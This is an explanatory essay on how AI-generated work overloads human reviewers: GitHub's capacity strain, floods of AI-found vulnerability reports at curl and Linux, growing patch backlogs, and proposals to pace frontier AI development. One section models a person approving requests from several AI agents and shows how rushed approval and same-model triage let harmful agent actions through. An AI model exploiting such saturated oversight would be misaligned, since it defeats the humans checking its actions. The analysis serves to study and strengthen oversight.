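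In April, Hochstein had already interpreted GitHub's troubles in Surfing Complexity's *Life comes at you fast*, using three of the nine patterns that Woods has identified in complex systems: tempo, lag and saturation. Tempo had increased because activity was growing faster than before. Hochstein doubted that GitHub could cope just by adding machines and expected it to need a redesign, which takes time. During that lag, the system runs close to saturation and outages are more likely. Each outage takes engineers away from the redesign, which makes the lag longer.

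He doesn't work at GitHub and inferred this from its public posts. GitHub has since partly supported him, saying that its operational practices didn't keep up and that it moved teams onto reliability work. But the engineers weren't stuck in the loop he describes, since between May and August they raised the share of GitHub's load running on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, from 12% to about 58%.

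One of GitHub's August repairs shows how briefly such work can relieve an overload. Engineers moved a third of the jobs off an overloaded cluster of machines, which cut peak processor use in its cache from 98% to 80%. GitHub estimated that this would give it three more months. If processor use is proportional to load, the load can grow by 22.5% before use returns to 98%. Commits were growing by that much about every five weeks, so if the load on this cluster grew as fast, processor use would return to 98% in about five weeks instead of three months.

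### Code waiting for a reader

A company can buy more processors faster than it can find people who know a project well enough to judge changes to it. GitHub's figure of 130 million merged pull requests doesn't show how many of them a person read. Reviewers can keep up with a rising number of pull requests by reading each one less carefully, and the count would look the same.

AI agents account for a growing share of the code in important projects. AI World (2026) tracked contributions to critical open-source software. Human-authored contributions grew from around 300,000 to 400,000 in a few months, then fell for two months in a row from March. AI tools probably helped with many of the contributions during the rise. At that pace, agents would write more pull requests than people within a year, though AI World calls this projection seemingly unrealistic.

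Many code reviewers are now AI systems too. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* ranks bots by the number of pull requests they review, and CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, has been first since mid-2025. The ranking doesn't count the faults the bots find, so it doesn't show whether they save human reviewers time.

Reviewers also have other work. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, fell behind on pull requests in the first half of 2026 because security reports took up their time.

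### Vulnerability reports at curl and Linux

People have installed curl perhaps 30 billion times, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. When someone reports a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker could exploit), curl's small team has to verify it, judge how serious it is, write a patch, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish an advisory.

Many of the early AI-generated security reports to curl were nonsense. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, recounts in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the team stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. By spring most of the reports were accurate, and he found this harder to deal with because the team feels obliged to fix real flaws.

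Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that curl was receiving more than one report a day in May, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. The reports also came in bursts. In a weekly email that month, Stenberg mentioned 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as curl had received in two months two years earlier. He was spending almost all his working days on the reports, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

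The team then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, describes almost immediate relief. The maintainers took time off and reviewed some of the pull requests that had been waiting. He had expected a flood of reports when the form reopened, but counted only seven in the first week of August, one of them a confirmed vulnerability. That is about the rate in May, so July's reports seem to have disappeared instead of piling up. Nobody knows how many real flaws went unreported.

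The relief didn't last. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and that the team brought it forward by a few weeks because one of them was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. An Anthropic researcher had found that flaw with the company's AI scanner. If the report had arrived during the July pause, the fix would have come later.

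Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders can help. Stenberg acknowledges that each report still takes as much work as before, and that attackers have slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix.

On November 5, Anthropic's scanner sent the curl team, which had asked to be included, 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team judged 5 to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and 3 not to be bugs at all. The remaining claim was wrong, and its suggested patch would have created the flaw it described. When he wrote, 11 of the bugs were still open, and the maintainers hadn't yet looked at 23 other bugs in the same email. They had also raised their standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, partly to save work, so the 11% confirmation rate isn't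 comparable with earlier rates.

The developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, have had a similar year. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a Linux maintainer, as saying that the security mailing list went from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day. Most are correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Almost every day, different people now send in duplicate reports of the same bug. By May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, was calling the list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. He blamed people who find the same bugs with the same tools, and said that maintainers spend their time forwarding reports and explaining that a bug has already been fixed.

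These duplicates are another problem caused by many people depending on the same few AI models. Unlike the duplicate claims at the dispute desk, they don't come from impatience, so faster replies wouldn't prevent them.

Tarreau (2026) proposed new instructions that send most reports straight to the developers responsible for the faulty code, so that the security team handles fewer messages. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*, Torvalds also asked people to include a patch with each report, which moves some of the work back to the person using the AI tool.

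### The bottleneck moves to the next stage

Finding flaws was, until recently, the hard part of software security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report on the company's effort to find flaws in important software before attackers do, says progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

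Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws it has disclosed in open-source software, and a message in Openwall's security mailing list archive (2026) preserves the totals from May.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

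The number of unpatched flaws tripled, even though the share that had been patched doubled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic disclosed about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about 3.

Some delay is normal, since developers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But at 21 a day, only about 1,900 flaws would be waiting even if every project took the full 90 days. Anthropic says it probably misses some patches that come without an advisory, which may account for part of the difference. Curl's experience also suggests that maintainers consider many reported vulnerabilities unimportant.

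Something similar may be happening in science. For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

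These are the scientists' own impressions, and a longer list of hypotheses can help if it gives them better ones to choose from. A growing backlog is more worrying in security than in most laboratories, because an attacker can exploit an unpatched flaw, while an untested hypothesis usually does no harm.

### One person approving the work of several agents

Suppose one person has to approve the actions of four AI agents. Each agent sends six requests an hour, and the person needs two minutes to work out what each request would do. That makes 24 requests and 48 minutes of work an hour, which leaves 12 minutes to spare.

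The company then doubles the number of agents. The person now gets 48 requests an hour but can properly examine only 30. If the agents work on other tasks while they wait, the queue grows by 18 requests an hour and reaches 144 by the end of an eight-hour day. If they stop and wait for an answer, they are idle more than a third of the time. Either way, the person is obviously holding up the work.

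The person would clear the queue by spending only 75 seconds on each request. Suppose 1 request in 100 is harmful, and the person catches 90% of the harmful ones when spending two minutes on each request but only half when spending 75 seconds.

| | Requests a day | Harmful requests a day | Harmful requests approved a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 agents, two minutes for each request | 192 | 1.92 | 0.19 |
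| 8 agents, 75 seconds for each request | 384 | 3.84 | 1.92 |
| 8 agents, two minutes each for 30 requests an hour and the rest approved unread | 384 | 3.84 | 1.68 |

When the number of agents doubles and the person overseeing them rushes the checks, there are ten times as many harmful approvals. A manager would see twice the output and no queue. As in other cases of decompensation, the usual measures look fine while the person compensates, in this case by checking less carefully.

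The calculation assumes that the person is as alert in the eighth hour as in the first. Approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as the requests keep coming, would make the results worse. Meiklejohn, an engineer with thirty years' experience, writes that in his new way of working "the day is a queue", with short responses and constantly changing contexts. Stenberg and Torvalds describe similar strain from reports. These accounts are good evidence that such work is draining, but they don't measure how many bad requests a tired person approves. A company could measure this by occasionally inserting harmless requests that the person ought to refuse and recording how often the person approves them.

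### AI as added capacity

AI can also do some of the checking and repairing. Several results from 2026 suggest that language models can help reduce the risk of saturation, although Hochstein is skeptical and thinks they are more likely to add to it.

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Companies using another Claude model patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic, which sells the models and reports both figures, explains that these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who must coordinate with whoever found the flaw. AI tools therefore add the most capacity where the people who find a flaw also have the authority and staff to fix it.

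Linux developers are also fixing vulnerabilities faster. Each release used to fix about 500 publicly cataloged vulnerabilities, and recent ones have fixed nearly 2,000, according to *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026). These counts don't show how many flaws are still waiting to be fixed.

Curl has benefited less. Stenberg mentioned in June that its maintainers use four AI tools of their own. Many AI-generated reports now come with a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be hard to produce. Some of the patches in the November batch were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

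Sorting requests could help the person with eight agents. If a program automatically approves the 60% that look safe, about 19 an hour remain, and the person can spend two minutes on each. Even if the program wrongly approves 5% of the harmful requests, only 0.56 harmful requests a day get through, compared with 1.92 when the person hurries through every request. Sorting would let fewer through unless the program wrongly approved more than 44% of the harmful requests, which could happen if it ran on the same model as the agents and made the same mistakes.

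The company could easily lose this benefit by adding more agents, as Woods says organizations tend to do. With sixteen agents, about 38 requests an hour would remain after sorting, and the person would have to hurry again.

In the long run, whether AI exhausts its overseers or relieves them depends on whether their capacity to check work grows faster than the work itself. Even when it does, a large backlog can build up before capacity catches up. Suppose a team receives 100 items a day and can check 50. The work doubles every year, and the team's capacity doubles every six months. Capacity catches up after a year, when both reach 200 items a day, but by then about 13,000 items are waiting, and the team needs another seven months to clear them. If the team burns out in the meantime, capacity stops growing and the backlog may never clear.

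Capacity also has to grow at the stage that has the backlog. Better scanners don't help a project that lacks people to write patches, and faster patching doesn't protect users who never install the update.

### Slowing the work down

An overloaded team can also try to limit the work that reaches it. Curl closed its form for a month, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

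Some people in the AI industry want to limit the pace of AI development for everybody. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

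Neither proposal derives from Woods's theory, which isn't about how fast anyone should develop AI. The theory does give a reason to compare demand with the capacity to meet it, but a government that made this comparison could just as well respond by paying for more evaluators.

The wait between models would need to be at least as long as the time it takes to evaluate one. Suppose an evaluation team needs 75 days to examine a much stronger model. If a new one arrives every 60 days, the team falls 15 days further behind each time. With 90 days between models, it finishes with 15 days to spare. If evaluations took more than 90 days, perhaps because models had become more complicated, one team would fall behind even with the longer wait.

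Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The concern is reasonable, because a company as large as Anthropic can afford assessments and delays more easily than a smaller competitor. But a rule could favor Anthropic and still give evaluators the time they need.

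A wait of this kind would do little for the maintainers of curl and Linux, because it would apply to building new models. Anyone could keep scanning the maintainers' code with existing models.
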